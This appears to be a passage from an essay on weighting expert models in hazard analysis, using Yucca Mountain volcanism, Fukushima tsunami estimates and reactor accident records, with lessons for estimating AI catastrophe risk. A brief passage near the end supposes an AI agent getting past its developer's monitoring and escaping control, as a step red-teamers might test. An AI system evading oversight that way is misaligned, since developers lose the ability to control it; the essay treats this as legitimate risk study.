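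For the waste store, the distinction barely matters. The highest 95th percentile any of the ten experts gave was 78 hits per billion years, and even at that rate the chance of a hit within 10,000 years is under 0.1%. The analysts could therefore multiply the yearly frequency by the number of years. This shortcut does not work for probabilities of several percent per decade.

### The 1996 Yucca Mountain study

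The analysts put the ten experts' logic trees into a common layout with 24 kinds of fork, though no expert was unsure about all of them. A hit meant that molten rock entered the waste store, whether or not it reached the surface.

The early forks cover the length and direction of dikes, whether the eruption rate is steady or changing, how far back the relevant record goes, and how large a region to consider. The spatial model comes next and describes where new eruptions are likely. Some experts treated eruptions as equally likely across the region. Others drew zones with separate rates, fitted an oval field to the known volcanoes, or let each past eruption raise the chance of another nearby, with the effect fading over distance. The nearest cluster of volcanoes is in a neighbouring basin, Crater Flat, so the estimate depends heavily on how far its activity might spread towards the mountain.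 The later forks cover the number of eruptions at each of seven volcanic centres, the number of undetected eruptions, and the statistical uncertainty in the rate.

For every route, a computer divided the region into squares one kilometre across. It multiplied the yearly frequency of eruptions in each square by the chance that a dike from there would reach the store, then added up the products. The figures below, from *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, give the result for each expert in hits per billion years.

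| Expert | Mean | 5th to 95th percentile | Largest source of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wendell Duffield | 1.6 | 0.09 to 4.3 | Rate estimated from few eruptions |
| Alexander McBirney | 4.3 | 0.7 to 18 | Spatial model |
| George Walker | 5.8 | 1.0 to 15 | Rate estimated from few eruptions |
| Mel Kuntz | 9.9 | 0.3 to 31 | Rate estimated from few eruptions |
| Bruce Crowe | 11 | 0.7 to 35 | Time period |
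| Richard Carlson | 14 | 1.0 to 45 | Rate estimated from few eruptions |
| Richard Fisher | 18 | 3.4 to 41 | Rate estimated from few eruptions |
| Michael Sheridan | 18 | 2.9 to 47 | Rate estimated from few eruptions |
| William Hackett | 30 | 5.6 to 78 | Spatial model |
| George Thompson | 33 | 7.2 to 74 | Rate estimated from few eruptions |
| All ten, equally weighted | 15 | 0.5 to 49 | |

Duffield's estimate is low because he used only the past million years, expected most eruptions to stay in Crater Flat, and was 99% sure that no eruption had gone undetected. Thompson thought it equally likely that there were no undetected eruptions and that there were as many undetected eruptions as known ones.

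The analysts gave each expert's whole distribution a weight of one-tenth, as they had planned. The resulting mean is 15 hits per billion years, or 1.5 in 100 million a year. In later accounts, Coppersmith and colleagues put it at 1.6 in 100 million, and the NRC review reports 1.7 after a recalculation for a changed tunnel layout.

The highest branches again contribute the most to the mean, but a much smaller share than in the example of models A and B. Thompson and Hackett together account for 43% of the mean, and Duffield for about 1%. Removing Thompson from the panel would lower the mean to 12.5, while removing Duffield would raise it only to 16.

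### Which forks mattered

The last column of the expert table comes from splitting the variance, which is the weighted average of the squared distances between the routes' results and the mean. The variance between the experts' means and the average variance within their own trees add up to the total. At Yucca Mountain, differences between experts made up only about a third of the total. If discussion had brought all ten means together but left each expert's own doubts unchanged, about two-thirds of the variance would have remained.

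Within the experts' trees, about 40% of the variance came from estimating a rate from so few eruptions. The choice of spatial model accounted for about 14%, model settings for 13%, and the eruption counts at the volcanic centres for 11%. Better mapping could settle some of the counts, but the rate would still have to be estimated from a small number of eruptions.

Variance squares each estimate's distance from the mean, so it mostly reflects disagreement about high values. Disagreement over whether a risk is 1 in a billion or 1 in 10 billion adds almost nothing to it. This suits a decision that depends on the mean, but it would mislead anyone asking why the low estimates differ.

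A simpler check is to fix one fork at a time. The analyst gives one of its branches a weight of 1, recalculates the mean, and repeats this for the other branches. A *tornado diagram* shows the results as horizontal bars, with the longest at the top. The bars for the teaching example would be as follows.

| Fork | Lowest mean | Highest mean | Length of bar | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
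| Time period | 2.2 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 46% |
| Region | 3.5 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 49% |
| Eruption count | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 2% |

The remaining few percent of the variance comes from combinations of forks. The time period has the longest bar, but the region accounts for slightly more of the variance. This is because the bars don't reflect the weights, and the longer period, which gives the low result, has a weight of only 0.2. A long bar can belong to a branch with very little weight, so it helps to print the weights beside the bars.

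Powers and colleagues drew tornado diagrams for 40 places in California and ranked the forks in the logic tree by how much they affected the estimate. The formula for ground shaking and the extra uncertainty attached to it had large effects. The largest possible earthquake away from known faults made little difference, although experts had weighted three values for it. Powers and colleagues suggest that analysts could merge the branches that make little difference and get nearly the same spread of estimates from a much smaller tree.

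At Yucca Mountain, using every expert's longest maximum dike length instead of the shortest changed the mean by only about 30%, since most of the danger came from eruptions close to the repository. The four types of spatial model gave means within a factor of two of each other. An assumption shared by every tree had a larger effect. Each tree represented an eruption as a dike lying at random across a point, whereas most earlier analyses had treated eruptions as points. Treating them as points lowered the mean from 15 to 5.7 hits per billion years. The analysts had good reason to use dikes, which are more realistic, but because the trees had no branch for this choice, a breakdown of their variance would not have shown how much it mattered.

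The analysts also tested how much the result depended on who was on the panel. They recalculated the result for every possible smaller panel and for 1,000 simulated panels of ten, drawn from the original members with repeats allowed. They concluded that repeating the whole process would not give a significantly different answer. That conclusion is reasonable if the ten were typical of qualified volcanologists, but resampling them could not show the effect of a view that none of them held.

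### New data and the regulatory cut-off

The NRC review cites a 2002 assessment that the buried volcanoes suggested by the 1999 survey might leave the probability unchanged or raise it as much as tenfold, depending on their age. Drilling and dating largely settled the question. According to *The impact of new data on an expert elicitation of the probability*, most of the buried rock was more than 5 million years old. The youngest buried group was about 3.9 million years old and lay 20 to 25 kilometres to the south. There had been no recent volcanism to the east.

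The experts' new range, published in 2008, ran from about 0.6 to 100 hits per billion years between the 5th and 95th percentiles. The 1996 range, recalculated for the changed layout, was 0.74 to 55, so the ratio between the ends grew from about 75 to about 170. The mean rose slightly while the median fell slightly. Similarly, if model A's estimate fell from 0.001 to 0.0005 and model B's rose from 0.1 to 0.12, the median would halve while the mean rose from 3.1% to 3.6%. The new data had ruled out the most alarming reading of the survey, but the experts' wider set of models included more complicated shapes for eruptions.

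Under the repository rules, the Department of Energy could ignore events with a probability below 1 in 100 million a year, or 10 per billion years. The 1996 mean of 15 per billion years and the slightly higher mean of 2008 were both above this threshold, but the margin was small enough for some of the choices described above to change the result. The 1996 median was about 9, so the result depended on using the mean rather than the median. Treating eruptions as points would also have put the mean below the threshold, as would some changes to the panel. Of the 252 groups of five that could be drawn from the ten experts, 25 have a mean below 10. Seven of the ten experts' individual means were at or above the threshold, if Kuntz's 9.9 is counted as 10.

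Crossing the threshold meant that the Department had to work out how much radiation an eruption would release, but it did not disqualify the site. The Department used the full distribution of frequencies in that calculation. If the size of the release does not depend on which frequency is right, the expected dose is the mean frequency times the average dose from a hit, and the rest of the distribution affects only the spread. NRC staff used a single frequency of 100 per billion years in their calculations, which makes the expected dose about six times as high as the recalculated 1996 mean would. The NRC review criticised this frequency as overly conservative because it was close to the top of most published ranges. The review also reported preliminary calculations in which the dose, weighted by probability, was only a fraction of the legal limit.

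## Reporting the result and saying what a weight means

Few seismologists who give model B a weight of 0.3 mean that there is a 30% chance that B is true, though readers will probably take it that way. Seismologists have argued since 2005 about what a weight does mean. The answer doesn't change the arithmetic, and OpenQuake combines the branches in the same way whether its users treat a weight as a probability or as a degree of confidence. But the meaning affects whether analysts should publish only the mean or the whole spread of results.

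### What a weight might mean

The law of total probability fits best if a weight is the probability that a model is true, but every model is a simplification. A volcanologist who fits an oval to a group of volcanoes does not believe the field is an oval. Bommer and Scherbaum (2008), in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, also doubt that the branches of a real logic tree ever exclude each other and cover every possibility.

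Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, accepts that no model is true and treats a weight as the probability that a model is better than the others on the list. Exactly one model must be the best, so the weights have to add up to 1. But "better" needs a definition. If the true risk is 2% per decade, model A's 0.1% is closer in percentage points than model B's 10%, but A is too low by a factor of 20, while B is too high by a factor of only 5. A list also has a best model even if all its models are bad, so the residual scenario has no place on it. And if A is the best of a bad list, the risk need not be close to 0.1%, although the mean is calculated as if it were.

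Scherbaum and Kuehn proposed in 2011 that a weight is a subjective estimate of how certain it is that the model is the one that should be used, as Mäntyniemi, Malm and colleagues (2023) put it in *Valorization of probabilistic seismic hazard results in Finland*. Which model should be used depends on the purpose, since one that is good enough for ranking sites may not be good enough for designing a reactor.

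Treating weights as probabilities requires the expert to be consistent. An expert who thinks A deserves twice the weight of B, and B twice the weight of C, is inconsistent if they also think A and C deserve the same weight. Runge and Scherbaum (2012), in *The Quantification of Consistent Subjective Logic Tree Branch Weights for PSHA*, describe software that checks for such conflicts. The expert compares a few models at a time, and the software finds the weights that best fit all the answers and reports how much the answers disagreed.

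Marzocchi and colleagues treat a logic tree as a technical tool for producing a range of reasonable models, and the results as a sample that represents scientists' uncertainty. A weight then has no specific meaning as a probability, and there is no need to keep the number of branches small. However, they still use the weights to calculate the sample's average and spread, and they want each weight to reflect confidence in the model and its overlap with other models, so someone still has to choose the weights. Motaghed, Eftekhari and colleagues (2023), in *Logic tree branches' weights in the probabilistic seismic hazard analysis*, tried several ways of selecting and weighting ground-motion models for a site in Tehran, and the calculated shaking varied by up to 50%.

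For a catastrophe that has never happened, Scherbaum and Kuehn's definition seems the most workable, as long as the analysts state what the model will be used for. Analysts can apply it without claiming that any account of AI development is true. It also allows a residual branch, because an analyst can believe that none of the listed models should be used.

### The case for the mean

McGuire, Cornell and Toro argue in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* (2005) that anyone who needs a single figure for a decision should always use the mean. They point out that this agrees with modern interpretations of probability and with the way safety goals and cost-benefit analysis already work. If a catastrophe would cause a fixed loss, the expected loss is that loss times the mean probability, however much the models' estimates differ. Musson goes further and rejects percentiles as inconsistent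 with treating the logic tree as a set of probabilities.

The mean probability of heads for Tim and Tom's biased coins, 0.54, is not the long-run frequency of heads if the same boy keeps tossing the same coin. By the same reasoning, Marzocchi and colleagues conclude that the mean hazard is not the true hazard. But 0.54 is still the fair price, in dollars, of a bet that pays a dollar if the next toss is heads. Whether the coin stays the same affects the fair price only when a bet depends on several tosses. The probability of two heads in a row is 0.54 × 0.54, or 29%, if someone draws a new coin for each toss, but 33% if the same coin is tossed twice, because a first head makes it more likely that the coin is one of Tom's.

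An unprecedented catastrophe is like the coin drawn once, and extinction could happen at most once. The mean is therefore a reasonable basis for a decision about the next decade, but it shouldn't be read as the rate at which catastrophes would occur.

*Treatment of Uncertainty*, the National Academies' 1997 review of the earthquake guidelines, gives a stronger argument for the mean. Percentiles describe only epistemic uncertainty, and the amount of it depends on how the analyst builds the model. One seismologist may assume that earthquakes strike at random places in a region. Another may model a set of hidden faults and be unsure where each one is. They know equally little, and their means will be about the same, but the second will report a much wider range.

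Suppose one analyst thinks that either model A or model B is right but doesn't know which. The median risk is then 0.1% per decade, the 95th percentile is 10% and the mean is 3.07%. A second analyst thinks conditions switch at random from decade to decade, matching model A 70% of the time and model B 30% of the time. The mean for the next decade is still 3.07%, but because this is a single model, the median and the 95th percentile are also 3.07%. Under a rule based on the median, the second analyst's risk would count as about 30 times the first's, although both would accept the same bet on the coming decade.

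### The case for percentiles

Marzocchi and colleagues count Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer among those who describe the hazard with percentiles. The best argument for using percentiles is that two estimates with the same mean can deserve different amounts of trust. If the results for one site span a narrow range and those for another span a wide one, the next study is more likely to change the second site's estimate, perhaps by a lot.

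They also answer the charge that percentiles are arbitrary. An analyst can separate chance variation from epistemic uncertainty by first naming a set of observations to treat as interchangeable, such as successive years at one site, each with or without shaking above a certain strength. Chance variation is whatever determines the frequency within that set, and epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of that frequency. This works for earthquakes but is much less convincing for AI, because successive decades of AI development are not interchangeable and an extinction would end the series.

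The National Academies' panel accepts one exception to using the mean alone, which it takes from a 1995 study by Veneziano. A decision should take into account whether new evidence could change the mean during the life of the project. Suppose a dam's owner must rebuild it if its mean risk of failure rises above 5% per decade, and models A and B describe the risk. The present mean of 3.07% is acceptable, but if research is about to show which model is right, there is a 30% chance that the mean will jump to 10% and the owner will have to rebuild. The owner therefore has a reason to build more strongly from the start, because rebuilding costs far more than the owner would gain from a fall in the estimate. This reason would not apply to a dam with a well-understood risk of 3.07% that no research will change.

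Estimates of AI risk fall under this exception. New systems and test results arrive every few months, and some decisions, such as publishing a model's weights, are hard to reverse. A government given a mean estimate of 3% therefore needs to know whether everyone accepts roughly 3% or the figure averages conflicting estimates that next year's evidence might reconcile.

For this purpose, the panel suggests reporting the mean implied by each expert's judgments. At Yucca Mountain, these means ranged from 1.6 to 33 hits per billion years. Because each figure is a mean, it does not depend on which uncertainties the expert labelled as chance. The panel admits that this is only a substitute for predicting how the estimate will change, since it assumes that new evidence will prove one of the present experts right. Reporting each expert's mean still seems a better way to show disagreement about AI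 than reporting percentiles.

### How much the choice matters

The choice between mean and median matters only moderately in most earthquake studies. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas (2026), in *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments*, collected 30 studies of individual sites, nearly all of them nuclear. For a given annual frequency, the mean strength of shaking was usually 1.0 to 1.5 times the median, and most studies were near 1.2. Frequency falls quickly in these studies as shaking gets stronger, so a ratio of 1.2 in strength corresponds to a ratio of roughly 1.3 to 1.9 in frequency. For models A and B, the mean is 31 times the median.

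The gap between the mean and the median tends to grow as events get rarer. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas note that the mean often lies near the median for fairly frequent shaking but rises to about the 84th percentile for very rare shaking. Ake, in *Uncertainties in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analyses for Regions of Low-to-Moderate Seismic Potential*, shows the same pattern in the earthquake study for Yucca Mountain and attributes it to lopsided uncertainty. For one nearby fault, the experts' estimates of the time between large earthquakes ran from 5,000 to 75,000 years. Ake, who worked for the US nuclear regulator, says a hazard study should aim for an unbiased mean, but warns that omitting some of the uncertainty can bias it. An analyst who plans to publish only the mean therefore still has to consider the extreme branches.

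Regulators differ on whether to use the mean or the median. In Finland, according to Mäntyniemi and colleagues, engineers design nuclear plants for the level of shaking whose median estimated frequency is 1 in 100,000 a year. A country that used the mean with the same logic tree and the same frequency would usually require a stronger plant.

The mean is also less stable than it looks. The National Academies report that the two American studies of the 1980s ranked the nuclear sites in about the same order, but that the Livermore study's means were consistently higher. In 1992 the seismologist Allin Cornell proposed taking studies whose range was hard to trust and multiplying their median by the ratio of mean to median in better studies. Nobody could do that for AI, because there are no better studies to take the ratio from.

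A more useful response is to publish a margin of error for the mean. McGuire (2012), in *Precision of Seismic Hazard Evaluations in Central and Eastern North America*, asked how far the mean would move if other experts repeated the study with the same data. Where several teams had given estimates, McGuire divided the standard deviation of their results by the square root of the number of teams. Where there was only one logic tree, McGuire varied its weights at random, typically letting the largest weight at a fork move by about 0.1. The standard deviation of the mean was at least 25% of the mean for shaking with an annual frequency of 1 in 10,000, and at least 35% for 1 in a million. McGuire suggests that analysts can treat changes smaller than these as insignificant.

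Applying the first method to the ten volcano experts gives a standard deviation of about 3 hits per billion years around the mean of 15, so the regulatory threshold of 10 was only about one and a half standard deviations below the mean. For models A and B, changing B's weight by 0.1 in either direction gives a mean of 2.1% or 4.1%. These margins cover only the choice of experts and weights, not mistakes that all the experts share.

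Analysts also have to say what they averaged. Suppose two models have equal weight, and in both the frequency falls to a quarter whenever the strength of shaking doubles. At a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, the first predicts shaking of 0.1 g (a tenth of the acceleration of gravity) and the second 0.4 g. The average of the two strengths is 0.25 g. If the analyst instead averages the frequencies at each strength, the mean frequency is 1 in 10,000 a year at 0.29 g. Most studies average frequencies, but Bommer and Scherbaum think averaging strengths may be more rational, given how engineers use the result. The same ambiguity would arise if experts on AI estimated how many deaths have a 1% chance of occurring, instead of the chance of a million deaths.

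### Fitting a curve to the branches

If the results of a logic tree are only a sample, a statistician can estimate the distribution that they came from. Marzocchi and colleagues call this *ensemble modelling*. They illustrate it with two Italian cities, Cosenza and Bologna, using five models of earthquake rates and three of ground shaking, which make 15 branches. For each city they calculate the weighted mean m and variance v of the 15 probabilities, then choose the beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, that has the same mean and variance. Its two parameters are

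α = m × k and β = (1 − m) × k, where k = m(1 − m)/v − 1.

The curve extends beyond the highest and lowest branches. Marzocchi and colleagues calculate that the true value has a 13% chance of lying outside the range of 15 results. They treat the true value as a sixteenth draw from the same source, which has 2 chances in 16 of being the highest or the lowest. For example, if five equally weighted models give risks of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 10%, the mean is 4%, k is 37.4, and the fitted curve gives about a 5% chance that the true risk is above 10%. The percentiles of the five results stop at 10%, so they cannot show that possibility.

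Fitting a curve to the branches assumes that they are an unbiased sample. But analysts choose the models deliberately, and if the models all share an assumption, the curve will be too narrow. Marzocchi and colleagues concede that fitting a curve may introduce error, but they think it is no more subjective than treating the branches as if they covered every possibility.

A single-peaked curve can also be badly wrong. Marzocchi and colleagues fitted beta distributions to 7,200 results from a California logic tree. The curve fit the results for Los Angeles, but in Redding, in the north of the state, the results fell into two separate groups. An average for Redding falls between the groups, so it doesn't show that there are two. Similarly, a beta distribution fitted to models A and B puts more than 40% of the probability on risks between 1% and 9%, although neither model gives a risk in that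 range.

Whether to fill the gap between two peaks in the results depends on why it is there. If the analysts think they have sampled the possibilities fairly, they should keep both peaks. If they modelled only two extremes and the truth could easily lie between them, a smooth curve is more sensible. Suppose estimates of AI risk split into a low group and a high group. If the split comes from assuming either very slow or very fast progress, the gap is probably an artefact, because intermediate speeds are possible. If it comes from a question with only two answers, such as whether a particular safety technique works at all on more capable systems, the gap may be real, and the analysts should state which question causes it.

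### What to publish

A good study can report a wide range. Musson points out that analysts sometimes know an uncertainty exists but have no way to express it, so new information can widen the stated range without making anyone more ignorant. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas found that repeated studies of the same site usually reported less uncertainty over time. But at Yucca Mountain the later earthquake study reported more than a preliminary one, probably because it examined the uncertainty more thoroughly. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas recommend that every study report its total uncertainty and suggest comparing it with the usual range, though they warn that analysts may anchor on earlier studies.

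The analysts considered model C, which gives a 50% risk, but left it out of the tree. A short report on the tree with only models A and B might contain the following.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Meaning of a weight | The panel's probability that the model is the one to use for decisions about the next decade |
| Mean | 3.07% per decade |
| Margin for the weights | 2.1% to 4.1% if B's weight changes by 0.1 |
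| Percentiles | Median 0.1%; 95th percentile 10% |
| Shape | Two separate groups, with no model between 0.1% and 10% |
| Main source of the mean | Model B, which supplies 98% of it |
| Excluded models | C, with the reason; a weight of 0.1 would raise the mean to 7.8% |

Readers outside the field may take the 95th percentile to mean that a catastrophe is 95% certain, so the report should explain it in a sentence. A 95th percentile of 10% means that at least 95% of the weight is on models that put the risk at 10% or less. A larger study should also report each expert's own mean and the weights and results of the main branches, so that a reader who disagrees with a weight can change it and recalculate.

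## Checking weighted estimates against what happened

A hazard study can satisfy all its reviewers and still be wrong. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission concedes that no quantitative test can rule this out, so users have to rely on the procedure and the reviewers' approval. These have some value because they can catch carelessness and favouritism, which often lead studies astray. But a panel can accurately represent the full range of views its profession can defend while the profession itself is mistaken. Only events can reveal that kind of error, and this takes longer when the events are rarer.

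### Testing earthquake estimates

The obvious test is to compare how often the ground at a site should exceed a given strength of shaking, according to the study, with how often instruments have recorded it. Suppose the estimated frequency is 1 in 475 a year, which is about a 10% chance in 50 years. Fifty years of records would then have a 90% chance of containing no such shaking, and a 59% chance if the true frequency were five times as high. A record with no such shaking therefore favours the study's estimate over the higher one by only 1.5 to 1.

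Pooling records from many sites makes errors in the estimates easier to detect. With a hundred sites, the study would predict strong shaking at about 10 of them, against 41 if the true frequency were five times as high. But one large earthquake shakes many sites at once, so the records are not independent. A pooled test can also miss errors when the estimates are too high in one region and too low in another. Nuclear engineers also care about much rarer shaking, with a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year at each site. A hundred sites with 50 years of records each would be expected to have only half such an event in total.

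Marzocchi and colleagues cite four published tests, from 1981 to 2010, that used only the mean estimate, and they warn that testing this way can lead to reliable models being rejected. For example, the mean chance of heads for Tim and Tom's coins is 0.54, but a hundred tosses of one coin will produce about 30, 40, 70 or 80 heads, depending on the coin. A standard test would therefore reject 0.54 about nine times in ten.

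Warner Marzocchi and Thomas Jordan proposed a different test in 2014. They treat the whole set of models as a claim about where the true frequency lies, and look for results that the set cannot explain. Suppose the hundred tosses produce 55 heads. This is almost exactly the mean, but it is about three standard deviations from the result expected from the closest of the five coins. The most likely explanation is that somebody used a sixth coin. When the truth lies outside everything the analysts considered, Marzocchi and Jordan call the mistake an *ontological error*.

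In practice, they compare the observed frequency with a smooth distribution inferred from the models. A smooth curve from 0.3 to 0.8 would include 0.55, so they would not notice the sixth coin. The wider a study's stated uncertainty, the harder it is for any result to contradict it, so a study can pass simply because it is vague.

Francesco Mulargia, Philip Stark and Robert Geller reject probabilistic seismic hazard analysis altogether. In *Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?* (2017), they argue that nobody has validated it by objective testing, that its assumptions conflict with earthquake physics, and that several destructive earthquakes struck places shown as relatively safe on its maps. The last point is weaker than it sounds. If a map gives many places a small chance of strong shaking, some of them should be hit, so a test has to count all the places, including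 those where nothing happened. Under Marzocchi and Jordan's framework, analysts can answer the first point by naming the observations in advance and then testing the estimate against them. That reply seems right for moderate shaking. For shaking expected once in 10,000 years or less often, the critics are nearly right, because the records are too short for almost any test.

### The tsunami at Fukushima

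On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake off north-eastern Japan sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The plant lost power and three reactors melted down. Japanese engineers had already been working on logic trees for tsunamis for several years. *Logic-tree Approach for Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis and its Applications* (Annaka, Satake and Sakakiyama, 2007) described trees with forks for where earthquakes could occur, how large and frequent they were, and how far off the calculated wave heights might be. Tsunami and earthquake experts weighted the rival hypotheses by questionnaire. Engineers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, introduced a similar approach in *Development of a Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis in Japan*. According to TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* (2011), the company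 presented a trial analysis at a conference in 2006.

The figures that later circulated for the plant are unreliable. One put the frequency of a tsunami above 5.7 metres at about 1 in 400 years. Woody (2012) had shown it at a conference but retracted it after learning that it was for Yamada, a town farther north on a coast where narrow bays amplify the waves. The Express Tribune's *Japan engineers knew tsunami could overwhelm Fukushima plant* reported a 10% chance, on the most conservative assumptions, that a tsunami would test or overrun the plant's defences within 50 years. That is about 1 in 475 a year, close enough to the Yamada figure that both may come from the same graph.

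The weights are better documented. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers' *ロジックツリーの重みのアンケート結果(平成20年度)* (2014) reports a fiscal 2008 questionnaire on logic-tree weights. Thirty-four of 39 people replied, though each question drew only 10 to 28 answers. The organisers counted each seismologist's weights four times, then rounded the totals to steps of 0.05 with the D'Hondt method, which some parliaments use to allocate seats. On a question with five options or fewer, an option with 4% of the total gets a weight of zero under this method, even though model B would still account for about four-fifths of the mean risk at a weight of 4%.

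The logic tree had no branch for a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima. For most stretches of sea floor, the questionnaire gave experts five ranges of magnitude to choose from, and none went more than 0.2 above the largest earthquake that the organisers had assumed from past events. Along the Japan Trench, which runs past Fukushima, the ranges stopped at 8.7. They went up to 9.0 for south-western Japan and 9.7 for Chile, so the organisers did not think such earthquakes impossible in general. The organisers also asked for written comments on giant tsunamis like the one off Sumatra in 2004, which was caused by several sections of a fault breaking together. They did not ask the experts to weight this possibility, explaining that they had no evidence of such a tsunami near Japan and were not ready to include it.

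Sugino, Iwabuchi and Imamura (2017), in *Scenario Tsunami Source Modeling and Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Assessment Method*, estimated how much the list of earthquakes mattered. They made two calculations for a point off the Fukushima coast, both as of the day before the tsunami. The first used the earthquakes in the government's pre-2011 assessments. The second allowed neighbouring sections of the plate boundary to break together, which produced 93 possible sources with magnitudes up to 9.6.

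| Annual frequency | Wave height, old list | Wave height, new list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 m | 4 m |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 m | 16 m |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 m | 25 m |

Their reconstruction of the 2011 tsunami reached 6.9 metres at that point. The estimated frequency of a wave that high was below 1 in a million a year with the old list and about 1 in 1,000 a year with the new one.

Bad luck is a poor explanation for the flood, even if people are looking at this estimate only because the plant flooded. If 200 nuclear sites had each relied on an annual estimate of one in a million for 40 years, the chance of such a wave at any of them would still have been only 0.8%. The new list has not passed a test either, because Sugino and colleagues designed it after 2011 and used that year's earthquake to decide how the fault should slip. Their estimate of how often large earthquakes occur did not need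 hindsight. They extended a line through the smaller earthquakes recorded from 1980 to February 2011, and it nearly matched the official estimate for earthquakes like the 2011 one.

So the list was wrong about the earthquake, but less wrong about the danger to the plant, because one branch of the 2008 questionnaire covered a type of earthquake that could have flooded it. These *tsunami earthquakes* raise much larger waves than their shaking would suggest. They had struck north of Fukushima in 1611 and 1896 and south of it in 1677. The experts gave a weight of 0.40 to the view that they occur only in those places, 0.35 to the view that they can occur anywhere along the trench but with less slip in the south, and 0.25 to the view that one as strong as that of 1896 can occur anywhere along it.

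TEPCO modelled the last possibility in 2008. According to the Science Council of Japan's *我が国の原子力発電所の津波対策* (2019), TEPCO's engineers placed the source of the 1896 tsunami in the trench off Fukushima and calculated that water would reach 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site. The ground around the four oldest reactors was at 10 metres, and the engineers calculated that water would be 2.6 metres deep around the reactor 4 building. In 2011 the water reached as high as 17 metres.

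The weight of 0.25 was not negligible. Three tsunami earthquakes in about 400 years, along some 800 kilometres of trench, is roughly one every 530 years for a stretch the length of the 1896 source. Multiplying that rate by 0.25 gives about a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of a full-strength tsunami earthquake off Fukushima. Not every such earthquake would have flooded the reactors, and the result depends a good deal on how the analyst models the earthquake. Sugino and colleagues' old list also allowed tsunami earthquakes anywhere along the trench, but they calculated the slip from the official magnitude instead of copying the 1896 source. Their estimated probability of reaching the 2011 wave height was still below 1 in a million.

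TEPCO did not use the logic tree to decide how high a wave the plant should withstand. It followed the Society's 2002 rules, which were not probabilistic and included no source on the trench off Fukushima. They led to a design height of 5.7 metres, which TEPCO raised to 6.1 in 2009. After the trial calculation gave 15.7 metres, TEPCO asked the Society to develop a proper source model and took no protective measures in the meantime. In Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*, a spokesman defended the company by saying that the trial assumed severe conditions without a reasonable source model. TEPCO had also calculated that a repeat of a great tsunami in the year 869 would reach about 9 metres and disable the emergency seawater pumps, but it took no measures against that either. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) criticises both TEPCO and the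 regulator for paying too little attention to evidence that large tsunamis hit the region about once every thousand years.

Another operator reacted differently to a much smaller warning. In 2007 Ibaraki prefecture published a tsunami forecast higher than the design height of the Tokai Daini plant, down the coast from Fukushima. The operator raised the walls around the seawater pumps to 7 metres. In 2011 the water there rose to about 6 metres, well above the pumps.

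The worst failure was in the use of the results. A hypothesis with a quarter of the experts' weight implied flooding around at least one reactor building, and that was reason enough to waterproof the emergency power supply while the seismologists were still debating. The missing magnitude 9 branch would have been the main failure if anyone had been using the tree to set the height of a seawall.

### Counting damaged reactor cores

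The record for reactor accidents is longer. The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By March 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,000 reactor-years, so that rate implies about 0.7 core melts. The actual number depends on which accidents count as core melts.

| What counts | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 |
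|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, and Fukushima as one accident | 2 | 1 in 7,000 | 16% |
| The same, plus Chernobyl | 3 | 1 in 4,700 | 3% |
| Every damaged reactor at the three plants | 5 | 1 in 2,800 | 0.08% |

Some people leave out Chernobyl because of its unusual Soviet design, but they should then also leave out the operating years of similar reactors. Others would add partial meltdowns in early power reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966. Five is the right count for estimating core melts per year of operation, but the 0.08% beside it is misleading because it is calculated as if the three Fukushima reactors failed independently, when one tsunami disabled them all.

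The study analysed only two American reactors, so a poor match with the worldwide record does not refute it. The record does suggest that the average reactor was three to seven times as likely to melt down as the study estimated for those two. That average also covers reactors that changed over time, because operators altered their plants and training after each accident.

### What analysts can check before a catastrophe

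Analysts can check the steps that lead to a disaster without waiting for one to happen. Drilling at Yucca Mountain tested estimates of how many volcanoes were buried there, though it couldn't test the chance that an eruption would hit the nuclear waste store. In Japan, a government safety body calculated what tsunamis of different heights would do to a reactor. Eco-Business' *Japan govt body detailed tsunami risks before March 11* reports that the body found a wave above about 7 metres, or about 15 metres if there was a seawall, was almost certain to damage the core. It could calculate this without knowing how often such waves occur.

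AI developers can test some steps too. If one scenario requires an AI agent to get past its developer's monitoring, a testing team can try to get past it first. If the results raise the estimated probability of that step from 0.2 to 0.6, and the probabilities of the other steps stay the same, the scenario's estimated probability triples.

Near misses show which steps have already happened together. In 2007 the same Japanese safety body applied a method called precursor analysis to 16 incidents at nuclear plants. For each incident, the analysts assumed that the same equipment had failed at a typical Japanese reactor and calculated the chance that core damage would follow. Fifteen of the incidents gave a probability below 1 in 100 million. The other was a flood at the Le Blayais plant in France in 1999, when a storm pushed river water into the basements of two reactors. The Science Council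 reports that the probability of core damage after such a flood was 3.5% for one common type of boiling water reactor. The analysts recommended watertight doors. They had identified flooding as the most serious danger four years before the Fukushima disaster, though they had not forecast a tsunami.

Precursor analysis depends on a good model of what follows each failure. Engineers know how a reactor behaves when its pumps stop, but nobody has a comparable model of what happens after an AI system escapes its developer's control. The same calculation for AI would therefore rest mostly on opinion.

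Forecasts that come due within months can also test people's judgment, though the record of AI forecasters so far is mixed enough to need separate treatment. Such forecasts help to choose between rival scenarios only where the scenarios predict different outcomes. If models A and B both predict that AI agents will soon manage month-long software projects, the agents' success will not change the weights.

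### Updating on a near miss

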